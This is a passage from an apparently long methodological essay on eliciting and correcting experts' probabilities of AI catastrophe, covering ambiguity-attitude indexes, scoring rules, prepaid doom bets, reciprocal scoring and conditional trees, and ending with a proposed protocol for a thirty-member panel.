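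To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This probably also made the model more accurate, because an insensitive expert would understate the probabilities of likely steps most. On the illustrative line, an expert who believes 90% answers 71%, and three such answers would cut the product of the probabilities by about half. Leaving those steps at their existing values ignores any help from AI, but AI could raise an 85% chance to at most 100%, a relative increase of about 18%.

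One expert gave the same estimate for every task when judging one part of the model, although the hardest task required a much more capable AI than the easiest. The expert may have been completely insensitive to this difference, or may have thought it over and decided that the tasks were irrelevant to that part. The tasks came from two tests of technical hacking skill, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these have little to do with steps such as tricking an employee. One expert's answers about one part of the model are also very little evidence about the group.

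Another expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. The researchers thought this expert had probably overlooked that figure. Insensitivity is an unlikely explanation. On the straight line, an answer can't be lower than σ times the belief, so σ would have to be below about one third even if the expert thought AI would make no difference.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. As the tasks became harder, they disagreed more about quantities but not about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that probabilities can't exceed 100%, which leaves less room to disagree. Insensitivity would also have made the experts' probabilities more alike. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure the experts' attitudes to ambiguity.

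The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary cybersecurity specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of some quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Forecasters can therefore agree closely on the probability of each step and still disagree about the total.

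The language model sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though its instructions specified that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks. The human experts' total estimates rose steadily with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest that the humans may have been more consistent partly because they saw all the tasks at once. If so, their consistency doesn't show that they would have answered the same way had they seen each task separately.

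Murray and colleagues calculated a total risk from each expert's answers and then combined the totals. Averaging each step across experts first can give a different result. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of two steps in a chain. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 50% and 50%. Multiplying each expert's answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 25%, which average 14%. But the average for each step is 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%.

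## Which betting designs separate belief from ambiguity attitude?

An analyst who knew an expert's τ and σ could correct much of the distortion that insensitivity causes in long lists and long chains. Some bets measure these numbers, which surveys and Delphi studies don't. Bets on human extinction are hard to settle because someone has to pay the winner afterwards, so this section assumes for now that many people survive the catastrophe.

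### Three events and their pairs

An expert's matching probability for AI catastrophe depends on both belief and ambiguity attitude, so measuring the attitude seems to require knowing the belief first. Ellsberg's urns avoid this problem because subjects have no reason to think red or black more likely. AI catastrophe lacks this symmetry, but *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that works without it.

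The researcher divides the future into three events, exactly one of which must happen. For AI they could be:

- AI causes the first catastrophe before 2050.
- Something else causes the first catastrophe before 2050.
- No catastrophe happens before 2050.

The expert gives a matching probability for each event and for each pair of events, such as "AI or something else". That makes six answers. If *s* is the average for the single events and *c* is the average for the pairs, the indexes are

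*b* = 1 − *c* − *s* for ambiguity aversion, and

*a* = 3 × [1/3 − (*c* − *s*)] for insensitivity.

Henkel used the same index *a* for bets on the weather.

As in those bets, the unknown beliefs cancel out, because each event appears once alone and in two pairs. For an expert who is neutral to ambiguity, *s* is one third and *c* is two thirds however likely they think an AI catastrophe is, so both indexes are zero. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) generalised the idea to other sets of events for which the unknown beliefs cancel out.

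Attitude to risk also cancels out, because the expert always chooses between two bets with the same prize, and a dislike of gambling makes both less attractive. Henkel notes that the index also doesn't depend on any insensitivity to known odds.

Take the illustrative expert from earlier sections, with τ = 0.125 and σ = 0.65, who believes that each kind of catastrophe has a 2% chance:

| Event | Belief | Matching probability |
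|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 13.8% |
| Something else | 2% | 13.8% |
| No catastrophe | 96% | 74.9% |
| AI or something else | 4% | 15.1% |
| AI or no catastrophe | 98% | 76.2% |
| Something else or no catastrophe | 98% | 76.2% |

The researcher sees only the last column. The averages are *s* = 34.2% and *c* = 55.8%, which give *b* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.35. If the answers follow a straight line, then

σ = 1 − *a* = 0.65 and τ = (*a* − *b*)/2 = 0.125,

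and the researcher can reverse the line to recover each belief:

P = (*m* − τ)/σ.

For AI this is (0.138 − 0.125)/0.65, or 2%. The other two single events come out at 2% and 96%.

The corrected beliefs always sum to 100%, because the method sets τ and σ to make them do so. Their sum is therefore no evidence that the correction worked. A better test is to add the answer for each event to the answer for its opposite. If one straight line fits all the answers, the three sums should be equal, and here they are all 90%.

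### When AI is more ambiguous than the alternatives

The line assumes that the expert distorts every event in the same way. That may be wrong here, because experts have some evidence about how often pandemics and wars kill large numbers of people and much less about AI. Suppose a maxmin expert is sure that the chance of another catastrophe is 2%, but thinks the chance of one caused by AI could be anything from 0.1% to 20%:

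| Event | Belief | Bet on it | Bet against it | Corrected with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1% to 20% | 0.1% | 80% | 6.7% |
| Something else | 2% | 2% | 98% | 8.6% |
| No catastrophe | 78% to 97.9% | 78% | 2.1% | 84.6% |

The indexes are *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.13, so the correction adds 6.6 points to every answer. It raises a firm belief of 2% to 8.6% and makes AI look like the smaller danger. The test of opposites reveals the mistake because the sums differ (80.1%, 100% and 80.1%).

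A different formula does better in this case:

P = 1/2 + [*m*(event) − *m*(opposite)]/(2σ).

Aversion that lowers both answers equally now cancels out, even if it is stronger for one event than for another. The formula gives 10.05% for AI, the middle of the expert's interval, and exactly 2% for the other catastrophe. But it still uses one σ for all three events, so it would fail if the expert were more insensitive about AI than about pandemics.

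How much we can trust the indexes also depends on the theory of ambiguity. *Belief hedges* presents them as valid under all popular models of ambiguity. Schmidt objects that the supporting result for the smooth model covers only a special case in which the ambiguity approaches zero.

### Why the correction fails for rare events

The illustrative expert's answer for AI was 13.8%. With the same τ and σ, an answer of 14% implies a belief of 2.3%, 13% implies 0.8%, and 12% implies −0.8%, which is impossible. An error of one or two points, which would hardly matter for an election, therefore determines whether the expert seems to believe in a real danger or in none.

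Henkel's five-point steps would have turned the answer of 13.8% into 12.5%, and the corrected belief would have been zero.

Errors in estimating the ambiguity attitude distort the calculated belief just as much. With the formula that compares opposites, the expert's belief is 2% if *a* is 0.35, 5.4% if *a* is 0.30, and −2% if *a* is 0.40. Researchers can reduce these errors by asking more questions in finer steps, but the expert would need great patience to give six answers accurate to a fraction of a percentage point.

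The straight line may also fit very unlikely events poorly. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu warn against extrapolating from events of moderate likelihood to rare ones. In their experiment, people gave a very unlikely event more weight alone than as part of a larger event. They add that such behaviour can turn a person into a "money pump", someone others could trade with repeatedly at a guaranteed profit. If the illustrative expert priced $100 tickets at their matching probabilities, they would pay $27.60 in total for separate tickets on the two kinds of catastrophe and sell a single ticket that pays out on either kind for $15.10. The tickets cancel out whatever happens, so the expert loses $12.50.

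### The indexes in use

When Baillon and colleagues put people under time pressure, *a* rose but *b* did not. This is what one would expect if *a* measures how well people tell likelihoods apart and *b* measures a preference. An expert who rushes through six unfamiliar bets may therefore appear less sensitive to likelihood than one who takes more time.

The largest field test is the Dutch panel of von Gaudecker and colleagues. To make the task simple enough for ordinary people to do online, they replaced long lists with three or four choices per event and adjusted the known odds after each choice. Before answering anything, participants started a random draw that selected which choice would be paid, so they had nothing to gain by choosing answers to influence later questions. Their ambiguity attitudes changed little between 2018 and 2021 and predicted how they invested their own money. The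 group that was nearly neutral to ambiguity held the riskiest investments, and the ambiguity-averse group held the safest.

So the indexes pick up something real. Recovering beliefs is harder, even for common events. The next table applies both corrections to the panel's average answers about the Amsterdam stock index:

| Change over six months | Bet on it | Bet against it | Participants' estimate of past frequency | Corrected with the line | Corrected with opposites |
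|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 10% | 36% | 52% | 31% | 3% | 14% |
| Loss of more than 5% | 36% | 56% | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| Anything in between | 56% | 42% | 47% | 94% | 82% |

It's hard to believe that people who thought the index had gained more than 10% about a third of the time gave it only a 3% chance of happening again. The uncorrected answers are much closer to their estimates of the past. The averages imply that *a* is 0.78, so both corrections divide by a very small σ, which magnifies every discrepancy in the answers. For example, participants valued "anything in between" at 56% but "a gain of no more than 10%, or any loss" at 52%, although the latter includes the former.

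Von Gaudecker and colleagues did not correct the averages in this way, and they allowed for each person's random errors. A researcher who does not allow for those errors will mistake careless answers for an effect of ambiguity and then overcorrect.

### Learning about new companies

Corrected beliefs did much better in an experiment on new stocks. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, recruited 64 finance students and used 328 companies that had recently joined the New York Stock Exchange. The students named selling prices for options that paid €20 depending on how an anonymous stock moved on its 21st trading day. "Up" meant a rise of more than 0.5%, "down" a fall of more than 0.5%, and "middle" anything else. The students saw no earlier returns for some stocks, a week of returns for another and a month for another. The median prices were:

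| Returns shown | Up | Middle | Sum | "Up or middle" as one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €8.50 | €7.50 | €16.00 | €12.50 |
| One week | €8.50 | €8.00 | €16.50 | €12.50 |
| One month | €7.50 | €7.50 | €15.00 | €13.50 |

The excess of the sum over the single option was €3.50 without any information and €1.50 after a month of returns. The researchers also estimated that a month of returns made the students less insensitive, though still not neutral, and did not change their aversion. A week of returns didn't help, perhaps because new stocks vary so much in their first days that the students could learn little from the returns. The journal version, *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes* (2018), also separates the students' attitudes from their beliefs.

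Selling prices, unlike matching probabilities, depend on attitude to risk, so the researchers had to ask six extra questions to measure that attitude. After they corrected for attitudes to both risk and ambiguity, the students' beliefs came close to how often the 328 stocks had gone up, down or neither. The students still slightly overestimated the chance of large moves.

This is the best evidence that a correction can recover beliefs, because the researchers could compare the results with what happened. But all three events had chances of very roughly one third, and at that level an error of a few percentage points matters little. The study also gives some reason to expect that experts will become less insensitive about AI as evidence accumulates, provided that they learn more from it than the students learned from a week of returns.

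### Other designs

Researchers have several alternatives to the six matching probabilities, and most of them remove only one of the two attitudes:

| Design | What the expert does | Removes risk attitude? | Removes ambiguity attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six matching probabilities | Compares bets on events with known odds | Yes | Yes, if the expert distorts all the events alike |
| Exchangeable events | Splits the future into equally attractive bets | Yes | Yes, if the bets are equally ambiguous |
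| Corrected scoring rule | Forecasts events with known odds as well as the catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Payment in lottery chances | Earns a better chance of a prize instead of more money | Yes | No |
| Mixing bets | Decides at which odds to hedge | Yes | Partly: reveals a range of probabilities |

### Repeated halving

Two events are exchangeable if a person doesn't mind swapping the prizes attached to them. In *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, Baillon (2008) explains that such events must seem equally likely, so if one of them has to happen, each has a probability of one half.

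To use this for AI, a researcher could ask an expert to name a number of deaths such that they would as happily bet on AI killing more people than that by 2050 as on it killing fewer. The researcher then splits the upper half in the same way, and repeats this until the number is large enough to count as a catastrophe. The answers might be:

| Halving | Deaths caused by AI | Chance of more |
|---|---|---|
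| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 25% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 2 million | 6.3% |
| 5 | 20 million | 3.1% |
| 6 | 200 million | 1.6% |
| 7 | 800 million | 0.8% |

It therefore takes about seven halvings to reach 1%. The expert never compares AI with an urn or a die. Both bets have unknown odds, so an expert who dislikes unknown odds has no reason to favour either. In *The Rich Domain*, Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2011) built on this idea by treating each source of uncertainty separately. They found people's probabilities within each source, then measured how those probabilities translated into willingness to bet.

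But small errors build up. If the expert's "halves" are really 55% and 45%, seven splits could leave a chance of 1.5% or 0.4% instead of 0.8%, depending on whether each split keeps the larger or the smaller part.

The method also needs a quantity that the expert can keep dividing. Chew, Sagi and Wang (2021), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Theory*, say that research in this tradition tends to rely on infinitely divisible sources of uncertainty. Deaths from AI may not be one. An expert who sees a 60% chance that AI kills nobody can't make the first split, because no number of deaths divides the possibilities into two equally likely ranges.

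The two bets may also not be equally ambiguous. The seventh split, for example, compares a disaster that kills 200 million to 800 million people with one that kills more than 800 million. An expert who dislikes ambiguity and finds the larger disaster harder to judge will want a lower threshold before betting on it, so the method will understate its probability.

Baillon found in an experiment that the method avoided one bias, a preference for betting on events whose workings people know, but that the resulting probabilities might still not add up. *Learning under ambiguity* reports that Abdellaoui and colleagues found support for exchangeability in all but one of their tests. The exception involved an unfamiliar source of uncertainty and hypothetical payments, and bets on an AI catastrophe would probably involve both.

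### Correcting a scored forecast

A quadratic score paid in money gives the right incentives only to someone who values each extra dollar equally. Most people would accept a slightly lower average payment in return for a safer one, so they shift their reports towards 50%. For example, a forecaster whose utility is the square root of the payment should report 3.6% when they know the chance is 1%, and 26% when they know it is 20%.

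Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) proposed a remedy in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*. The researcher first scores the forecaster on events with known odds, such as draws from a transparent urn, and plots each report against the true chance. The researcher then uses this curve to convert the forecaster's other reports into probabilities. For example, if the forecaster reports 3.6% for an AI catastrophe, and the curve shows the same report for draws with a 1% chance, the corrected probability is 1%.

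This correction removes risk attitude but not ambiguity attitude, because there is no ambiguity in the urn. A maxmin forecaster reports as if the least favourable probability in their belief interval were true. With an interval from 0.1% to 20% and the same square-root utility, they would report 26%, which the curve corrects to 20%, the top of the interval. Their corrected report for "no catastrophe" is 80%, so the two corrected reports sum to 100% and do not reveal the forecaster's ambiguity aversion.

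### Paying in chances of a prize

A simpler way to deal with risk attitude is to fix the prize and let the forecast determine the chance of winning it. Karni (2009) described one version in *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities*. The expert names a percentage, and the researcher draws another at random. If the drawn number is higher, the expert gets that known chance of the prize. Otherwise, the expert gets the prize only if the event happens. Naming too high a number can leave the expert with the bet on the event when the known chance was better, and naming too low a number can do the reverse. The best answer is therefore the matching probability, which still reflects both belief and ambiguity attitude.

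Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, applied the idea to scores. With the quadratic score, an expert who reports a 20% chance of catastrophe wins the prize with a chance of 96% if there is no catastrophe and 36% if there is one. Schmidt gives the reason why risk attitude drops out. If *S* is the score and *w* is the prize, the expert's expected utility is

E[*S*] × [u(*w*) − u(0)] + u(0).

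The prize is always the same, so its utility only rescales the expected score and can't change which report is best. But a maxmin expert still shifts their report towards one half, as under any quadratic score.

The incentive to be exact is very weak when the event is rare. Under this score, reporting *r* when the event's probability is *p* lowers the chance of winning by (*r* − *p*)². An expert who believes 1% and reports 5% lowers their chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, worth 16 cents on average if the prize is $100.

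People may also misunderstand the rule. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), participants who received full details of how each report affected their chances of winning gave more false reports than those who were told only that honesty was in their interest. The false reports tended towards the centre of the scale. When participants chose directly among the pairs of winning chances behind the reports, most did not pick the pair that should have suited them best.

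The lean towards the centre appeared even when participants knew the true odds, so ambiguity can't have caused it there. In a forecast of AI catastrophe, the lean would look just like insensitivity, but a few questions with known odds would help distinguish the two.

### Watching when people hedge

Mixing bets use hedging, which spoils a scored forecast, as a source of information. In the simplest form of Schmidt's design, an expert chooses among three ways to win the same prize, all based on a known chance *k* that the researcher varies:

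- Bet on catastrophe, and win for certain if it happens.
- Bet on no catastrophe, and win with a chance of *k*/(1 − *k*) if it doesn't happen.
- Hedge, and win with a chance of *k* either way.

An expert with a single probability never strictly prefers the hedge, because one of the bets is always at least as good. A maxmin expert whose interval runs from 0.1% to 20% looks at the worst-case chance of winning:

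| *k* | Bet on catastrophe | Bet on no catastrophe | Hedge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.05% | Bet on catastrophe |
| 10% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 10% | Hedge |
| 30% | 0.1% | 34.3% | 30% | Bet on no catastrophe |

This expert hedges whenever *k* is between 0.1% and 20%, so the range of odds at which they hedge is their belief interval. The bets pay in chances of a fixed prize, which removes the effect of risk attitude. Schmidt also argues that mixing bets are fairer to people who distrust the randomising device. When such people choose between a bet on an event and a known lottery, they avoid the lottery and look less averse to ambiguity than they are. Mixing bets use the device whichever option the person picks.

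If the expert follows the smooth model instead of maxmin, they still hedge only at values of *k* inside their interval, but perhaps not at all of them. The range where they hedge widens towards the full interval as the prize becomes more valuable. With a small prize, its width depends on both how averse the expert is to ambiguity and how much the probabilities they consider possible vary, so a narrow range could come from firm beliefs or mild aversion.

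Schmidt tried the design on 88 students with a €10 prize. About 82% of them hedged at two or more values of *k* for at least one of the three events with unknown odds. Participants hedged less after seeing ten draws from the unknown urn, as expected if hedging reflects ambiguity. A few also hedged when they knew the odds. Participants with more experience of statistics and gambling did this less often, which suggests that some hedging comes from confusion.

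People who like ambiguity never hedge, so they look the same as people who are neutral to it. This matters for AI because many people seek ambiguity when a gain is unlikely, as it is in a bet on catastrophe. Schmidt proposed an extended design, not included in the experiment, that offers the hedge against each bet separately. An expert who rejects the hedge both times, at more than one value of *k*, likes ambiguity.

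The experiment also varied *k* in steps of ten percentage points, from 10% to 90%. An expert whose interval ran from 0.1% to 5% would never have hedged, so they would have appeared to have no ambiguity. For AI catastrophe, a researcher would need values of *k* such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%.

Even if an interval is measured perfectly, we can't tell from it alone where the expert's best estimate lies. Schmidt uses the midpoint, which worked well on average for the urns. But if an expert gives 95% weight to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and 5% weight to a 20% chance, the midpoint is about 10%, while the weighted average is 1.1%.

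## What can replace a bet when nobody could be paid after the event?

Survivors of an AI catastrophe could in principle collect on a winning bet, but the prize might be worth much less to them than it is today. If shops are empty and banks have failed, $100 buys very little. An expert who expects this will undervalue a ticket that pays out on catastrophe, however likely they think catastrophe is.

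Suppose an expert who is neutral to ambiguity believes that catastrophe has probability P. The prize is worth *u* to them if catastrophe happens and *v* if it doesn't, so a bet on catastrophe is worth P*u*. A known chance *m* of the same prize can pay out in either case, so it is worth *m*[P*u* + (1 − P)*v*]. The expert finds the two equally good when

*m* = P*u* / [P*u* + (1 − P)*v*].

If the expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the prize would be worth a tenth as much after a catastrophe, the matching probability is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%.

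| Value of the prize after a catastrophe, relative to its value without one | Matching probability for a belief of 1% | Matching probability for a belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 36% |

The last row is for someone who would lose their home and savings in the catastrophe and would badly need the $100.

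The six bets that measure ambiguity attitude can't detect whether an expert expects money to lose value after a catastrophe. If the matching probability for "catastrophe" is *m*, the one for "no catastrophe" is exactly 1 − *m*, so the answers add up as probabilities should and both ambiguity indexes are zero. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and expects money to lose nine tenths of its value gives almost the same answers as one who puts it at 1% and expects money to keep its value. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) shows that infinitely many pairs of beliefs and values fit the same choices, so more bets of this kind don't help.

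Scoring rules have the same weakness. Under a quadratic score paid in money, a forecaster who doesn't mind risk multiplies the odds they believe by *u*/*v* before reporting them, which again turns 10% into 1.1%. Paying in chances of winning a prize doesn't help, because the prize's value also depends on whether the event happens. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a firm that asks someone for the probability that it will go bankrupt this quarter and promises to pay them when the quarter ends. They should say zero, because they get paid only if the firm survives, and zero is the best answer in that case.

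In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler found that a comparison with known odds reveals an expert's belief, even if the expert dislikes risk, as long as the expert has no other stake in the event. Hardly anyone meets that condition for an AI catastrophe. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra also address this problem in *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (1996).

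Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) offers two partial remedies. The first infers a person's other stakes from their earlier choices. Tsakas objects that this covers only stakes that resemble a side payment, such as shares in an AI company, and not a person's feelings about the event itself. The second requires prizes that are either enormous or hypothetical.

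Tsakas's own remedy uses bets on something related to the event, which he calls a proxy. In his example, a man is paralysed, and his wife would value money more if he recovered. He has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug instead of a placebo, and she doesn't know which he got. She says there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. Her probability of recovery must then be 25%, because 

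0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

So she gives him a 5% chance of getting the placebo and recovering, which means a 10% chance of recovery if he got the placebo. The value of money cancels out because each of her answers compares the drug with the placebo while holding his health fixed.

A proxy for AI catastrophe is harder to find. Tsakas suggests it could be whether a prediction came from a genuine expert or a charlatan, with a known chance of each. Suppose each is equally likely, and someone's belief in catastrophe would stay at 1% if the source was a charlatan but rise to 3% if the source was genuine. They should then say there is a 75% chance that the source was genuine if catastrophe happens, and a 49.5% chance if it doesn't. Rounding the second answer to 50% would make their calculated belief zero instead of 1%, and rounding it to 49% would make it 1.9%. The method also needs bets that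 pay out after a catastrophe, so it can't give anyone a reason to answer carefully about extinction.

### Bets paid in advance

Another solution is for the optimist to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. No money changes hands after a catastrophe, so it doesn't matter what money would be worth then.

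A pessimist who receives an amount A now and repays B after T years if the world survives should find the deal attractive when

A > (1 − P)B/(1 + *d*)ᵀ,

where *d* is the yearly rate at which they discount later money. The table gives the lowest chance of doom at which they should accept. The second bet is one that Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made in 2024 and that runs to the end of 2027.

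| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | $100 now for $200 after 13 years | €10,000 now for €20,000 after 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Any belief, even 0% | 29% |

Someone who discounts future money at 5.5% a year would accept Yudkowsky's terms without believing in doom. Caplan (2017) described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

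A more basic objection is that an ordinary loan gives a pessimist the same advantage, since a bank can't collect its debts after the end of the world either. *Doom loans* points out that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is the same as borrowing at 7.18% a year. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply than that should take a bank loan instead, whether they think the chance of doom is 1% or 90%.

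Colbourn's terms amount to borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation. According to the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he couldn't get a bank loan because his income was irregular, and his main motive was to show publicly how serious he was. He also wanted PauseAI to have the money early, and expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. He said he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which fits the first row of the table, but we couldn't have inferred that from the bet alone.

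He had trouble arranging further bets because he couldn't find a good way to guarantee repayment. Someone had told him that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. Even so, Caplan paid him $250 in 2026 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) adds that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. *You can't really bet on doom* suggests that someone certain of doom could empty their pension and remortgage their house. This is a fair challenge to people who say doom is nearly certain and soon, but a much weaker one to someone who says 10% by 2050, because that person will probably need the pension.

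Prepaid bets don't remove the effect of ambiguity attitude either. Suppose there is no discounting and the maxmin expert's belief interval runs from 0.1% to 20%. As the borrower, they worry that the world will survive and they will have to repay, so they would promise at most $100.10 for $100 now. As the lender, they worry that it won't survive, so they would demand at least $125 back. We would infer a 0.1% chance of doom from the first price and 20% from the second.

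### Predicting what other people will say

Researchers can also pay experts straight away for predicting one another's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes reciprocal scoring, in which the organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days, even for a question about 2100.

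If the penalty is the squared distance between a report and the other team's median, the best report is the average of the medians the forecaster thinks possible. This matches the forecaster's own belief only if they expect the other team to reach the same conclusion. Karger and colleagues argue that the other team will do so if everyone studies the question, expects the others to study it too, and cannot collude or take shortcuts.

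Lehmann describes how this can fail in a simpler game, where two players see a picture and win if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher with an unusual reason to expect catastrophe may leave it out of a forecast of what others will say. Using the median of a whole team reduces this problem, because private knowledge can still affect the median, but doesn't eliminate it.

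Some good evidence supports the method. Lehmann reports a trial in which Karger and others randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring or no scoring on ten forecasting tasks. Reciprocal scoring made the forecasts significantly more accurate than no scoring. But the participants were predicting the answers of superforecasters, not of another group like themselves, and they may have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth. The trial also used questions whose answers the researchers could check.

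Reciprocal scoring doesn't remove ambiguity, because a forecaster may not know how likely the other team is to give each answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the other team's median will be 1% and a 10% chance that it will be 10%. An ambiguity-neutral forecaster would report 1.9%. A maxmin forecaster who completely distrusts those odds would report 5.5%, halfway between the two medians, because that limits the largest possible error. Ambiguity therefore pulls reports towards the middle of the answers the forecaster expects from others, rather than towards 50%.

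Scoring forecasters on how well they predict the other team's answers also fails to remove a distortion the teams share. If everyone on the other team believes 1% but is insensitive to likelihood, with τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.9, they will answer 5.9%. A forecaster without this distortion who understands the other team will also report 5.9% and earn a perfect score. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

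The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to reward people for honest opinions even when they are in a minority. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ),

where *x*ₖ is the share who chose it and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

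For example, suppose everyone predicts that 20% of a panel will put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, and 30% actually do. Those who chose that answer score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the rest score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The less popular answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected. In theory, this scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately thinks the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts.

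The truth serum gives experts a reason to report an unpopular belief, which reciprocal scoring may not. But it rewards sincerity, so it doesn't correct an expert who sincerely reports a distorted sense of small probabilities. The score also depends on other people's answers and predictions, which may be as ambiguous to the expert as the catastrophe.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for rewarding forecasts without knowing the outcome and concluded that the evidence for them is too weak to recommend using them yet. Most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. However, Lehmann reports an encouraging result from Atanasov and others, who found that scoring forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcomes.

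### When a forecast of opinion looks like a forecast of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel shows how easily people can confuse the two kinds of answer. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

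The two can be very different. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the expert believes there is a chance P of rapid progress, the share they should predict is

0.9P + 0.2(1 − P).

An answer of 23% then implies that P is only 4%. An expert who believes 23% should answer 36%. The answer equals the belief only in special cases, such as when the expert is certain that the panel will be unanimous and correct.

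The institute asked respondents to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. But at least one respondent read the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress, and others may have done the same. The published 23% may therefore mix beliefs about AI with predictions about the panel, and correcting the report's wording can't separate them. Asking for both numbers, one after the other, would have made the difference obvious to respondents.

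### Questions that resolve sooner

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to events that forecasters can check within a few years. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would most change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if that event did or didn't happen.

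A question is useful only if its answer could plausibly go either way and would change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 1%. A warning sign with a 10% chance of appearing would raise this to 5% if it appeared, and its absence would lower it to 0.56%. Learning whether it appeared would move the forecast by 0.8 percentage points on average. If a sign would raise the forecast to 50% but had only a 0.1% chance of appearing, learning whether it appeared would move the forecast by 0.1 points on average.

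McCaslin and colleagues used a related measure to compare their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (P = 0.025). One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would take an action such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. These results rest on the judgements of only eight people, who were sceptical about AI risk, so other forecasters might rank the questions differently. The concerned experts gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions.

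Organisers can pay for these near-term forecasts while money still has its usual value. They can find out which forecasters predicted the warning signs well, and whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. If the warning sign in the example appears and the forecaster stays at 1%, either other news offset it or the stated 5% did not reflect their thinking well.

But nobody can check the 5% itself. Two forecasters could predict every event up to 2030 equally well and still disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of what follows. A consistent tree also doesn't rule out insensitivity, just as the panel's consistent forecasts for slow and rapid progress didn't.

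### A protocol for thirty experts

None of these methods pays experts for their beliefs about catastrophe without relying on something else, such as interest rates or other people's opinions. An alternative is to measure ambiguity attitude where payment is possible, then ask about catastrophe without payment and see whether the answers show the distortions that the measured attitude predicts. For a panel of 30, this could work as follows:

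| Stage | What each member does | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practice | Judges chances with known odds, including some below 1% | Fixed fee |
| 2. Near-term bets | Gives six matching probabilities for each of two AI questions due within a year, and repeats four of them | One randomly chosen bet |
| 3. Long-run questions | Gives probabilities for catastrophe, its complement, its parts and their union | Fixed fee |
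| 4. A week later | Answers stage 3 again in a new order, then predicts the panel's median | Prize for the best prediction |

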